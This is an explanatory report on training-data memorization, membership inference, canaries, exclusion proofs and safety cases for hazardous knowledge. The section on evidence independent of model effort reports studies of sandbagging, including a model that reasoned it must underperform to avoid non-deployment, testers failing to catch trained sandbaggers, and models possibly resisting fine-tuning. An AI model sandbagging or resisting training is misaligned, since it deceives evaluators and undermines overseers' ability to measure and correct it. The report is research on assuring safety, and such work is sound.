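Most text in a uniform sample of the web occurs only once or a few times, and models rarely memorize such text even without differential privacy. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi, 2026) therefore tests 14,460 passages that a model was likely to have memorized. Each is 100 tokens long and comes from the Pile, a public collection of training text, where it occurs at least five times and its first 50 tokens always have the same continuation. The test gave each model the first 50 tokens and checked whether it produced the other 50 exactly.

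VaultGemma did so for 7.6% of the passages, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B and 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma reached 9.8% and Gemma 2 2B reached 13.6%. When the continuations were 75 tokens long instead of 50, VaultGemma's rate was 4.3%.

These results don't contradict Google's test or its formal guarantee. Dreben points out that the two tests measure different things, and that nobody had agreed in advance which one should count. Outsiders also don't know whether VaultGemma was trained on the Pile, or how often each passage occurred in its training data. Some of the 7.6% may be text that any competent model would complete correctly, or text with many near copies, like the family-history pages that Liu and colleagues found. Diwan and colleagues excluded passages that repeated themselves, but that doesn't remove every predictable passage.

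One of their examples is hard to explain by prediction. VaultGemma received the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a string of 40 random-looking characters, and produced the second half. The chance of guessing those 20 characters is about 1 in 10²⁴. If only five sequences in VaultGemma's training data had contained the hash, the chance of reproducing it would be below 2 in a million under the group bound. So if Google's guarantee is sound, the hash almost certainly appeared in more than five sequences.

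VaultGemma's data could easily contain that many copies. Google sampled documents from its better sources more often, up to seven times each, though it sampled most sources fewer than three times. Each copy counts as a separate privacy unit under the guarantee. A one-page document that Google sampled seven times has a group ε of 14 and a δ term of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, even if it appears on only one website. Google also split long documents into several sequences, so a biography that mentions Szeged in four chapters may count as four units even without any copies.

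### Fewer copies or larger units

Deduplication, which removes repeated text before training, is the simplest way to strengthen the guarantee for a given document. Noor and colleagues cite Kandpal and others, who found that models regenerate a sequence much more often if it occurs more often in the training data. If a developer removed every exact repeat, the hash would appear in only one sequence, and the bound would then, for practical purposes, rule out the model reproducing it.

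A deduplication program, like a filter for near copies, would leave translations and rewordings of Varga's biography in the data. Che and colleagues describe deduplication as only a partial remedy for memorization. It is even less effective against the spread of facts, since people usually repeat a fact in their own words.

The developer can instead enlarge the privacy unit. With user-level privacy, all the data from one person counts as one record, so a secret that someone repeats in 50 messages has no more influence than the guarantee allows for all of that person's data. Sinha and McKenna consider this the better choice where the data clearly map to users, as in a messaging service. They chose sequences as the unit for VaultGemma because its training mixture draws on many kinds of sources. User-level privacy would not protect Varga even with a perfect record of who wrote each web page,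 because the biographer, the journalist and the schoolfriend are three different users. It limits what the model learns from each of them, but not what it learns about Varga.

A privacy unit containing everything that bears on a fact would address the worry about knowledge. The developer would group all the sequences that help reveal Varga's birthplace into one record and limit their joint effect. But someone would first have to identify all of those sequences, including the indirect clues, and filtering by topic failed at that task. A developer who could identify them all could delete them instead, which would remove their influence entirely without adding noise.

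Group privacy lets the developer work without the list, as long as it is sure that no more than k sequences bear on any fact that needs protection. It can then make ε for a single sequence small enough that the total for k sequences is acceptable. If ε grows in proportion to k, a total of 2 for a fact spread over 1,000 sequences requires an ε of about 0.002 for each sequence. The developer would then need far more noise than VaultGemma used, or far larger batches and datasets. The limit would also apply to every other group of 1,000 sequences, including those from which the model learns harmless facts.

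### Common knowledge is the purpose of private training

Differential privacy treats facts the same way whatever their subject. If a thousand people independently write that Szeged lies on the Tisza, removing any one of their pages hardly changes what a model would learn from the rest. The model learns something useful, and no single writer loses any privacy. Dwork and Naor's database of average heights works the same way, since it is built so that the average can be published. A privately trained model that failed to learn widely stated facts would be useless.

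Differential privacy works as intended for a secret that appears in only one or two places, such as a phone number in a leaked email, and nobody has to know that the secret is there. Hazardous knowledge is usually spread across many documents, because researchers publish methods, reviewers summarize them, textbooks and forums repeat them, and other models reword them. The developer wants to limit the effect of all that text, but the guarantee allows a model to learn what many documents share. How much the guarantee limits what a model learns about a published novel depends on how often people quote it.

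Differential privacy could still support a filter by limiting what the model learns from passages the filter misses. If a filter left only two sequences that name Szeged, and nothing else in the data narrowed the choice, a guarantee like VaultGemma's would cap the chance of a correct answer at about 5%. If it left 200, the basic bound would guarantee nothing, although a model might still learn little from so few mentions. None of these studies tested a filter together with private training. A developer who combined them would have to accept a model with much less general knowledge, as VaultGemma's TriviaQA score shows.

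## Can testing a model show that excluded content got in?

An outsider who distrusts a developer's training records can test the finished model, either by looking for traces of particular text in its probabilities or by checking whether it knows what the text says. Such a test can check the developer's claim only if the tester knows how often it is positive for content the model never saw and how often it misses content the model did see.

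Membership inference is a statistical test of whether given text was in a model's training data. Training on a passage usually lowers the model's loss on it, so a low loss may be a sign of training. But the loss on a page of Ilona Varga's biography may also be low because the biographer writes in clichés. The tester has to know what the loss would have been if the model had not been trained on the page.

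### The missing false-positive rate

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that for commercial models nobody can find this out. Suppose a test reports training whenever the loss on a text x falls below a threshold τ. Its false-positive rate is

FPR = P(loss on x < τ), taken over models trained without x.

To estimate this probability, the tester would have to train many models on the same data without x. An outsider does not know the rest of the data or the exact training procedure, and could not afford the computing power.

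Many testers therefore estimate the false-positive rate by measuring how often the test wrongly flags text published after the model's training data ended. But newer text covers different events, and earlier studies found that simple programs could tell it apart from the older text without consulting the model. Closely matched text would not solve the problem either, because the tester still has only one model. Zhang and colleagues imagine a text on which models not trained on it have a loss of 0 half the time, by luck, and 1 otherwise, while their loss on every other text is always 1. With a threshold of τ = 0.5, the test's true false-positive rate for that text is 50%, but a tester measuring it on the other texts would get zero.

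Another substitute compares the published text with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues suppose that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random, so that "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". They also suppose that a developer removes every excerpt of the books from its training data. The model will still assign a higher probability to the published text than to the version about Leo Osborne, because encyclopedia pages, reviews and fan sites all mention Harry Potter. The developer would therefore fail this test despite having excluded the books.

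### How strong the signal is under controlled conditions

Researchers who train the models themselves can measure the error rates. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion weights on samples of web text. For each text, they compared the loss of the model under test with the losses of models that had and had not trained on it. They report the AUC, the chance that the test scores a randomly chosen training text above a randomly chosen unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5. When the models read their data once, as is common in large training runs, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Many verdicts on individual texts could flip with the random seed that set the order of the data.

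Correctly identifying a text as training data also gave little information about whether the model could recite it. The test ranked texts by how likely they were to be in the training data of a 140-million-weight model, and 713 of the top 1,000 were. Even for the easiest of these to extract, someone who supplied the first 50 tokens would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of getting the next 50.

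In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) came closer to a real training run. They repeated the last 50-billion-token stage of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open model, using the official data in the official order. The only planned change was to replace a small part of the data with one document from each of 7,814 pairs, chosen by coin flip. The two documents in each pair came from the same kind of source and were similar in length and difficulty. The officially released model, which had trained on neither document in any pair, served as a twin for comparison.

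Across 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, adding a document to the training data once raised the average probability of its tokens by about 2% relative to its partner. The effect was in the expected direction in 85.4% of pairs, but it was too small to identify single documents. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the main test detected only 3.8% of the inserted documents, even with the partner for comparison, and an outsider would have a worse comparison.

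| Model that the tester compares with | AUC for single documents | Matched pairs needed to detect a collection |
|---|---|---|
| None (best of the tests tried) | 0.566 | – |
| Published checkpoint from before the last stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| Official run on the same data in another order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Twin | 0.767 | 13 |

The last column gives the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting that the model trained on the collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Small effects add up across articles, so a publisher with many articles can detect training much more easily than the author of one. But the publisher would also need matching articles known to have been left out of the training data, and the tests in the last two rows would also require someone to repeat the training.

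By these figures, a negative result on one document is very weak evidence that it was excluded. If a test flags 3.8% of the documents that were in training and 1% of those that were not, a negative result multiplies the odds that a document was in training by 0.962/0.99, or about 0.97. A positive result multiplies the odds by 3.8, which is still not much when few of the tested documents were in training. If only 0.2% of them were, over 99% of the flagged documents would not have been in the training data.

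Repeated documents are much easier to detect. At the same false-positive rate, the test caught 14% of research papers inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times, though Banaei and colleagues had only about 100 pairs at each level. The traces also fade, and documents inserted in the first sixth of the stage had lost at least 79% of their peak effect by the end. A single copy that appears early in a run of trillions of tokens may therefore be even harder to detect, although this experiment covered only the final stage for one small model.

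### When the model has read something similar

Banaei and colleagues also found that the model became better at predicting documents it had never seen. Relative to the twin, its log-probability per token rose by 0.042 on research papers left out of the data, more than the 0.023 that insertion itself added for the included papers. Most of the inserted text was research papers, and the model had apparently learned something about that type of document. A tester who had no comparable excluded papers could not subtract this gain, and could mistake it for proof that the model had trained on a paper.

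Near copies cause a more extreme version of this error. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-weight model many times on news articles, many of which several outlets had printed with small changes. They set the test's threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate on models trained on neither the article nor any other version of it. When the training data contained another version of an article but not the article itself, the test reported the article as present 99.7% of the time. After they removed the closest copies and retrained, the test still gave false positives because looser copies remained.

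A positive result is therefore compatible with a sound proof that the exact text was excluded. The test is better suited to checking a developer's claim that it removed all near copies. It is poorly suited to claims about facts, because a paraphrase may carry every fact in the original and the test rarely detects one. When the data held only a paraphrase, the test flagged the absent article 10% of the time with the threshold set at 5%. A single near copy probably has less effect during pretraining than during fine-tuning, because pretraining data is much larger.

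### Random strings

Zhang and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that avoid the problem of an unknown false-positive rate. The simplest uses a canary, a random string that a data owner plants in a document. If the string later appears in a model, it reveals that the model was trained on that document.

Suppose the publisher of Varga's biography draws eight hexadecimal characters at random and hides them in the code of the book's web page, where only web crawlers will read them. There are 16⁸ = 2³², or 4,294,967,296, possible strings. After the model's release, the publisher computes the model's loss on every possible string in that position and ranks them. If the string never influenced the model, the ranking was independent of the publisher's draw, and any string was equally likely to be the planted one. The chance that the planted string comes first is then

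1/2³² ≈ 1 in 4.3 billion.

More generally, if the planted string was drawn at random from N possible strings and the model never trained on it, the chance that it lands in the first k places is at most k/N, because only k strings can occupy those places. The calculation doesn't require retraining the model, since it relies on the randomness of the draw, which the publisher controlled.

The publisher doesn't need to score all 4.3 billion strings. If the planted string scores better than a million others chosen at random, this would happen by luck only about once in a million tries. The publisher can also combine weak results. Suppose it plants a different string in each of 100 pages, and the model ranks 70 or more of them in the top half of the possibilities. If the strings had no influence on the model, this would happen about once in 25,000 tries.

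The calculation is reliable only if the publisher chooses and reports canaries properly. A dishonest publisher could wait for the model's release, find the string the model ranks first, and claim to have planted it, so publishers should commit to their string before training starts. A publisher who tries 1,000 canaries and reports only the best must multiply by 1,000 the probability of one canary ranking first by chance.

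Even if a canary string genuinely ranks first among the alternatives, that shows only that the string reached the model somehow. Another site may have copied the page with its hidden code, or the developer may have used synthetic data from a model that had memorized the string. A canary that ranks no better than the alternatives is only weak evidence of exclusion, because the developer's cleaning software may have removed the hidden code and kept the chapter, or the model may have been trained on the string once and retained nothing. Canaries also have to be in place before the crawl, so they can't be used for most of the documents that developers want to exclude.

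### Watermarks and long quotations

A watermark spreads a random signal through the text itself. The owner uses a secret random key to sort the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, then writes or rewrites the text with slightly more green words than chance would produce. A model that trains on enough of this text picks up the preference, which the owner can detect by counting green words in its output. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected such training with high confidence when as little as 5% of the training text carried the watermark. That is a small share of a fine-tuning dataset but far more than any single publisher contributes to a pretraining corpus, so failing to detect a watermark after pretraining would be weak evidence that the publisher's text was excluded.

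Owners can also ask the model to continue a passage and see whether it reproduces the original. Zhang and colleagues bound the chance of a coincidence by roughly |P|/|U|, where |P| is the number of prompts the tester tries and |U| is the number of plausible continuations, which they assume are about equally likely. If each of 50 tokens could plausibly have been one of two, there are 2⁵⁰ continuations, and a tester who tries 1,000 prompts has about one chance in a trillion of seeing the original by luck. The bound is useless for "1 2 3 4", which has only one natural continuation.

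The calculation rules out luck, but the model may have learned the text from a near copy. Models retrained after an exact-match filter had removed certain passages still completed many of them word for word. A long quotation is therefore strong evidence that the model learned some version of the passage, but weak evidence against a proof that one particular copy was absent. The tester learns even less when the model fails to recite a passage, as with the 713 training texts that Hayes and colleagues identified.

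### Testing for absence

All of these tests look for signs of training, and failing to find any is weak evidence of exclusion. Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations*, give an example. An earlier method for testing whole datasets detected only two of five datasets that a model had trained on. Their own method, PRISM, tries to produce positive evidence that a model did not train on a dataset. It needs the model's token probabilities and a reference model known not to have trained on the dataset, and it has four steps:

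1. Make a copy of the reference model and fine-tune it on the dataset, while also training it to imitate the probabilities of the model under test. The altered copy stands in for what that model would be like if it had trained on the dataset.
2. Score every document under all three models by how surprising its least expected tokens are.
3. Rank the documents by score for each model, and measure how well the tested model's ranking agrees with those of the reference and the altered copy.
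4. Subtract the second agreement from the first, and repeat the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the documents. If the difference is reliably above zero, conclude that the model did not train on the dataset.

The idea is that roughly the same documents are difficult for models that have not seen them, and that training on the documents changes their order of difficulty. On a set of medical abstracts, a model that had never trained on them had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the reference and 0.42 with the altered copy. A version of the same model that had trained on the abstracts had correlations of 0.33 with the reference and 0.59 with the altered copy.

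Shetty and colleagues tested PRISM on eight datasets of 359 to 990 documents each. It correctly cleared four models that had not trained on them and never cleared the one model that had. When they tested that model on similar documents that were not in its training data, PRISM cleared it on seven of the eight sets and was inconclusive on the other.

PRISM's success depended on the choice of reference. It made no false clearances with a reference of 1 billion weights, but with references of 70 million and 160 million weights it wrongly cleared the trained model on three of the four datasets tested. Shetty and colleagues also chose the settings for the altered copy by checking which ones gave the right answers for models whose history they knew. An auditor of a commercial model has no such answers. The trained model had only 410 million weights, so the results don't show how large a reference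 the auditor of a leading model would need.

PRISM's p-value is also easy to misread. A small one means that the difference in agreement is unlikely to have arisen by chance from which documents were sampled. It does not give the probability that a model trained on the dataset would pass, which anyone relying on the clearance needs to know. Estimating that probability would take many models trained on the dataset. This is Zhang and colleagues' objection in reverse, because the tester cannot sample models that did see the data.

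PRISM also needs a reference model that was not trained on the documents, and Shetty and colleagues suggest choosing one whose training data ended before the documents came out. This is practical for this year's news articles, but almost every capable model has probably trained on an old biography or a 1970s textbook, or on a close copy. If the reference model has trained on the text, another model that did so may agree with it, and PRISM could wrongly clear that model. The method also assumes that the developer used all of the dataset or none of it. Most importantly for exclusion, PRISM measures the effect of training on these documents, so a model that learned the same facts from an encyclopedia could pass.

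### Two histories for the same weights

Suppose an auditor had every weight of the finished model and unlimited time. The weights might still not settle what the model trained on, because different data can lead to the same place. Take a model with a single weight w that learns to match numbers, with a loss of (w − x)²/2 for each number x. The gradient for x is w − x. A batch containing 1 and 3 has an average gradient of

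((w − 1) + (w − 3))/2 = w − 2,

and so does a batch containing 2 twice. The two batches produce identical training steps from any starting point, so nobody can tell from the final weight which one the developer used.

In a real network, two different batches would have to produce the same gradient for millions or billions of weights at once, which is far harder. But hardware noise means a Verifier who retrains part of a run has to tolerate small differences, so a forger only has to match the gradient approximately.

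Choi and colleagues list several ways to forge a training transcript. A forger who knows the current weights can write documents, or rearrange genuine ones, so that their gradient pushes the model in a chosen direction. The forger can also splice two runs together or claim that training began at weights close to the final ones. They report that earlier researchers had forged transcripts that supported false claims about training data, though only for small networks and under weaker rules than Choi and colleagues propose.

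Choi and colleagues' main defence against forgery is to tie the starting weights and the data order to the dataset's hash. Forgers must then choose all the documents before they know what weights the model will have when it trains on them. They think that finding a second dataset that fits would be infeasible, but they describe their methods as heuristics without a proof of security. The defence does not work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates its data during training and nobody can hash it in advance.

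Forging weakens any claim about a model's training history that rests on the weights alone, whether a developer or a copyright owner makes it. It doesn't change what the model can do, since the same weights give the same answers whichever history is true.

### What a correct answer shows

A knowledge probe is a question that tests whether a model knows a fact or can do a task. A correct answer that is unlikely to be a guess shows that the model has the knowledge, but not where the knowledge came from. Zhang and colleagues mention authors who sued OpenAI and cited ChatGPT's ability to summarize their books as evidence. A model could write such a summary after reading only the books' Wikipedia pages.

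An arbitrary detail can narrow down the source. Suppose Varga's biographer invents a cat for her and draws its name at random from a list of 1,024. If a model names the cat correctly on its first attempt, it either made a lucky guess, with a probability of 1 in 1,024, or learned the name from the biography or something derived from it. Because this canary is a fact rather than a random string, it can survive paraphrase and translation, so it tests whether the developer removed everything derived from the book as well as the book itself. However, few biographers would want to invent facts about their subjects, and a reviewer who mentions the cat spreads the name further.

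A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the model may know the fact but give it only under strong elicitation or after a little fine-tuning. A capable model might also underperform on purpose.

### Reading a proof and a test together

The table combines the developer's proof with the results of closed-book probes. Its first row assumes that the proof covers exact text.

| | The probes find the knowledge | The probes do not find it |
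|---|---|---|
| The developer has an exclusion proof | Open explanations: paraphrases, clues in other documents, another model's output, a training stage that the proof does not cover, or guessing. Next check: compare the score with guessing, then search the committed data for the fact in other words. | Open explanations: the exclusion worked, an unfiltered model would not have known either, or the probes were too weak. Next check: give the same probes to an unfiltered twin. |
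| The developer has no exclusion proof | Open explanations: the model trained on the content, or any of those in the cell above. Next check: look for long quotations and canaries, and ask the developer for a commitment to the data. | Open explanations: the content stayed out, the model saw it and retained too little, or the probes were too weak. Next check: elicit harder, then fine-tune and measure the reacquisition cost. |

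A proof and a correct answer in the top left cell do not contradict each other, because the model may have learned that Varga was born in Szeged from other documents. It would be much more serious if the model ranked a canary from the biography first among 4 billion candidates. Either the string came in through another model's output or probabilities, or the developer trained on something outside the committed data. An auditor should then ask for a replay of more of the run and for the training records of any teacher models.

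In the top right cell, comparing the model with its unfiltered twin shows how much of the model's failure is due to the exclusion. If the twin also fails the probes, the model may have failed because it is too small or the questions are too hard, and a larger model trained on the same filtered data could still pass. A developer who can't afford a full twin could train a smaller pair, although small models may score too low for the comparison to show a difference.

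Without a proof about the training data, a correct answer does not show where the knowledge came from. If the excluded material contains no canaries and the model does not reproduce it, the developer's records are the only remaining evidence of what the model was trained on. This may not matter for safety, because a model with hazardous knowledge needs other safeguards however it was acquired.

A developer that filters its data and publishes nothing about the filter is usually in the bottom right cell. Low scores after strong elicitation and further training are direct evidence about the model, whether or not the developer told the truth about the data. They apply only to the model tested, so the developer has to repeat the tests after every later stage of training.

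## What can exclusion proofs add to a safety case about hazardous knowledge?

A developer with an exclusion proof and a model that scores low on tests of hazardous knowledge still has to argue that the model is safe enough to release. Engineers in other industries do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety cases date from 1965, when the United Kingdom formally introduced them for its nuclear industry.

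*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to the most advanced AI models. It divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Its example objective is that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The scope covers who can use the model and how, for example through an API open to anyone with a free account. The reviewer, such as an auditor or regulator, assumes the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

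### Inability arguments

In the inability argument of a safety case, a developer claims that the model cannot do the harmful thing, even if asked. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with a control argument, in which the developer claims that measures around the model, such as monitors that block dangerous answers, prevent it from doing harm. If a model could do harm despite such measures, the developer can argue that it reliably behaves well, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

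In the usual inability argument, testers list the ways someone could cause harm with the model if it had no restrictions. They then design proxy tasks that are safe to run and that the model would have to manage before it could help cause that harm. They fine-tune the model on human demonstrations of these tasks, and it still fails. The developer must also argue that the fine-tuning would have brought out the ability if it existed, that the model will not gain the ability later, and that the testers were about as inventive as a real attacker.

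Exclusion evidence adds a different kind of support for the same conclusion, because the training data gives a reason to expect the failures seen in the tests.

### A claim tree for biological weapons

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) breaks a broad claim about cyberattacks into narrower ones until evidence can support each of them directly. It also records defeaters, which are reasons the evidence might fail to support a claim. The table does the same for an argument based on exclusion. The broadest claim is that, in a stated setting, the model gives a person with basic scientific training no significant help with a biological weapon, compared with what that person could do without the model.

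| Claim | Possible evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The model trained on nothing that the filter rejects | An exclusion proof | A training stage or starting weights that the proof does not cover |
| 2. The filter rejects nearly all text that states the target knowledge | Tests on labelled documents and audits of the text that remains | Text in plain words or another language that the filter misses |
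| 3. The knowledge did not return through another model | Commitments from the developers of every teacher model | A teacher whose training data nobody can examine |
| 4. The model cannot work out what is missing | Closed-book tests, including tests that allow long reasoning | A larger model trained on the same data |
| 5. Nobody can cheaply train the knowledge back in | Measurements of reacquisition cost | An attacker with better data than the testers had |
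| 6. The system does not supply the knowledge at run time | Controls on search, documents and prompts | A lapse in the controls, or published weights |
| 7. The model's general skills are not a significant help by themselves | Experiments comparing people with and without the model | An agent that plans and solves problems well |

An exclusion proof supports only the first claim. Even if the proof is flawless and the filter in claim 2 is excellent, the top claim can still fail because the model finds the information on the web or helps with planning, which no filter prevents. Developers do make claims like the top one. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic judged that the model gives only limited help to people who otherwise lack the ability to develop chemical or biological weapons, and said this judgement was uncertain.

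Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as true or false, but suggest that future cases could assign probabilities and carry them through the tree. If a reviewer thinks that each of the seven claims has a 90% chance of being true when the ones above it are true, the chance that all seven hold is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. An exclusion proof that makes the first claim certain raises this to 0.9⁶, or about 53%. The top claim may hold even if one of the seven fails, since a model with some hazardous knowledge may still be of little use to anyone, so 53% is closer to a minimum than an estimate. Still, in this example, certainty about the training data adds little while the other claims remain doubtful.

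### Evidence that does not depend on the model's effort

An exclusion proof has an advantage over evaluations if the model sandbags, meaning that it deliberately suppresses a capability while being evaluated. Low scores then add little to a safety case, because a reviewer cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or is hiding it.

Researchers disagree about how likely models are to sandbag of their own accord. As *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) recounts, van der Weij and colleagues showed that leading models can do badly on evaluations of dangerous capabilities while keeping their general performance. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) objects that the researchers had instructed the model to give wrong answers to questions that might provide dangerous information. It also describes an experiment in which a model learned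 that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of the questions correctly. The model did worse, and wrote in its reasoning that it had to underperform. That is closer to sandbagging of its own accord, but the researchers had still given it the reason to do so.

The evidence that testers can miss sandbagging is stronger. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some to underperform under certain conditions and others as decoys. A second team tried to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal states, and in the first phase it misjudged four of the five. The experiment was small and the first team was trying to deceive the second, but a developer who wanted to hide a capability would also try to deceive testers.

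Sandbagging does not weaken an exclusion proof, because a model cannot change what it trained on by answering badly. But claims 4 and 7 in the tree still rest on tests, and a model that had worked out the missing knowledge could hide it. This is most worrying for very capable models, which are better at inference and more likely to be able to sandbag.

Testers often use fine-tuning to expose hidden abilities, because a model that is holding back should improve quickly once it trains on correct demonstrations. Goemans and colleagues accept fine-tuning results as evidence against sandbagging but note that the method can fail, for instance if the demonstrations are poorly suited to the model. Clymer and colleagues add that an advanced model might resist the training. A low score after fine-tuning could therefore mean either that the model lacked the ability or that the fine-tuning did not work.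 Evidence that the relevant documents were never in the training data makes the first explanation more likely.

An exclusion proof also gives a reason to expect a model's low score on tests of hazardous knowledge to stay low after fine-tuning. Testers can't try every dataset and every length of fine-tuning that an attacker might use. If the knowledge was never there, the attacker has to supply it, which makes it more reasonable to extrapolate from the attacks testers tried. The extrapolation is still risky, because measurements of how much effort it takes to reacquire knowledge vary widely with the test.

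### Checking without seeing the data

Exclusion proofs can help when a developer and a government are unwilling to show each other their documents. A developer usually treats its training data as a trade secret, and a government may treat its list of dangerous documents as a state secret. Suppose a health agency wants to keep 500 papers out of every model. The agency could send the developer only the hashes of the papers, and the developer could prove that none of them is in the committed dataset without revealing any of the documents in it.

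The exchange leaks a little information, because a developer that has a copy of one of the papers can compute the same hash and learn that the agency considers the paper dangerous. The proof would also miss a copy with a different page header, so the agency would do better to ask for proof that a broader filter had run. If that filter uses keywords, someone must decide who may see them. Publishing the keywords would let anyone verify the rule, but it would also show everyone which terms experts consider most revealing. The American government withheld the Nth Country Experiment's reading list for a similar reason. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle keep both the keywords and the data private, but it would take more computation.

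Testing has its own secrecy problems, since the auditor needs hazardous questions, someone qualified to grade the answers, and a version of the model that does not refuse. An exclusion proof requires none of these, but the developer has to commit to the data and record the training as it happens, whereas a reviewer can decide to test a model after it is finished. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes the safety case as a document that engineers begin when development starts and maintain until they retire the system. Many AI developers write their safety cases shortly before release, if at all, which is too late to produce an exclusion proof.

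The proof is also most useful to regulators, customers and rival companies, which have no reason to take the word of the developer's engineers about what they filtered. The developer's own board can ask the engineers, though it might still want a proof to guard against mistakes or a dishonest employee.

### From removed documents to risk

Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case must show that the resulting risk is acceptable, not just that the developer followed a standard or used the best available tests. Even a rigorous proof that the developer ran a filter on all its training data establishes only which procedure the developer followed.

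Nobody knows how to convert the share of documents that a filter removed into a probability of harm, so a developer that removed 8% could not tell a regulator whether 5% would have been too little. The share removed is a poor measure even of what the model knows, since gpt-oss, which was trained with some biology data removed, did about as well on biology benchmarks as a model without those cuts.

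Tests have a similar weakness, but a tester can compare the model's score with people's scores, and there is no equivalent comparison for a number of deleted documents. Goemans and colleagues propose measuring how well a technical non-expert and a cybersecurity apprentice do on the same tasks, then checking whether the model helps the non-expert reach the apprentice's level. They admit that such experiments are expensive and that paid volunteers may not behave like real attackers.

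The quality of the filter is also hard to establish. Suppose auditors read a random sample of 10,000 of the roughly 375 million documents that O'Brien and colleagues' filter left in the corpus, and find no target knowledge. By a standard rule of thumb, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 10,000 documents in the corpus contain any, which still allows about 113,000 documents. To lower that limit to 1,000, they would have to read more than 1.1 million documents and find no target knowledge. A language model could do the reading, but the audit would then be limited by the model's ability to recognize the target knowledge.

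The strong part of the argument may also lend undeserved credibility to the weak parts. Buhl and colleagues note that critics say safety cases in other industries give a false sense of assurance. A hurried reviewer may remember that the case contains a cryptographic proof but forget that the proof concerned only the first of seven claims.

### A worked example

The value of an exclusion proof depends on what other evidence the reviewer has. The numbers in the following example are invented. Before seeing any evidence, a reviewer considers three possible states of a model and estimates how likely each piece of evidence would be in each state.

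| State of the model | Starting probability | Low score on a weak test | Low score on a strong test | Developer has a valid proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It learned the target knowledge from documents that state it | 45% | 40% | 1% | 1% |
| It can supply the knowledge another way, for example by inference | 5% | 60% | 20% | 50% |
| It cannot supply the knowledge | 50% | 95% | 95% | 50% |

The weak test consists of plain questions, and the strong test adds careful elicitation, fine-tuning and tasks that require long reasoning. The proof shows that the developer trained on no data that a good filter would reject. A developer will therefore almost never have a valid proof for a model that learned the knowledge from documents stating it. The filter does much less to stop a model from inferring the knowledge, so the reviewer expects a valid proof as often for a model that can infer it as for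 a harmless one.

Suppose the model gets a low score on the weak test and the developer has no proof. The two dangerous states together have a weight of

0.45 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.21,

and the harmless state has a weight of 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.475. The chance that the model is dangerous is therefore 0.21/(0.21 + 0.475), or about 31%. With a proof, the reviewer multiplies each of the three weights by the matching figure in the last column before dividing. This assumes that, once the state of the model is known, having a proof does not affect the test result.

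| Test evidence | Chance that the model is dangerous, without a proof | With a proof |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 50% | 11% |
| Low score on the weak test | 31% | 7% |
| Low score on the strong test | 3.0% | 2.1% |

The proof reduces the risk by more than three quarters when added to the weak test, but by less than a third when added to the strong test. The strong test already nearly rules out models that learned the knowledge directly, so most of the remaining risk comes from models that can infer it, and the proof provides no evidence against those.

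The proof also reduces the reviewer's error if they misjudge the test. Suppose the reviewer thinks the test is strong, but the model is sandbagging, so the test is no better than the weak one. Without a proof, the reviewer estimates the risk at 3% when it should be 31%, and with a proof, they estimate 2.1% when it should be 7%. Even 7% would be far too high for a weapon that could kill thousands.

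These results depend heavily on the filter. If a poor filter leaves in many documents that state the knowledge, a developer can have a valid proof for a model that learned from them. If the probability of this rises from 1% to 20%, the chance that a model with a low score on the weak test is dangerous rises from 7% to 18%. A reviewer with only the developer's unproven word that a good filter had run might also use 20%, to allow for mistakes and dishonesty, and would reach the same 18%. An outsider therefore gains most when the proof is sound and there is separate evidence that the filter works.

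### Models with public weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses its other defences, so the safety case depends entirely on the inability argument. Goemans and colleagues point out that the developer cannot take such a model offline after release, because other people hold copies, so its safety case needs more foresight. O'Brien and colleagues observe that open models tend to trail closed ones in ability by only six to twelve months, so a problem that first affects closed models soon affects open ones.

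Filtering is attractive here because it is one of the few safeguards that someone who receives the weights cannot simply switch off. It also takes little computation. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the classifier in their filter used 0.83% as much computation as training the model, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 processors. Publishing the weights also lets outsiders check them against a training record.

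Claim 5, on reacquisition, is the hardest to support. In Buhl and colleagues' illustration, the safety case allows for the improvement someone could achieve through additional training that uses 10% of the original computation. For O'Brien and colleagues' models, which trained on 550 billion tokens, that would be about 55 billion tokens if computation is proportional to text. Their longest attack used 305 million tokens, about 1/180 as many. Few attackers could find 55 billion useful tokens on a narrow subject, but the published test still covers only a small part of the range in the illustration.

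If the dangerous data is hard to obtain, an attacker's lack of it may protect better than the cost of computation. Filtering would then work best together with controls on access to the data, which the recent study of protein language models also recommended. Excluding freely downloadable papers from training is a much smaller obstacle to an attacker. Claim 6 fails outright for open models because nobody can monitor the documents people give to their own copies.

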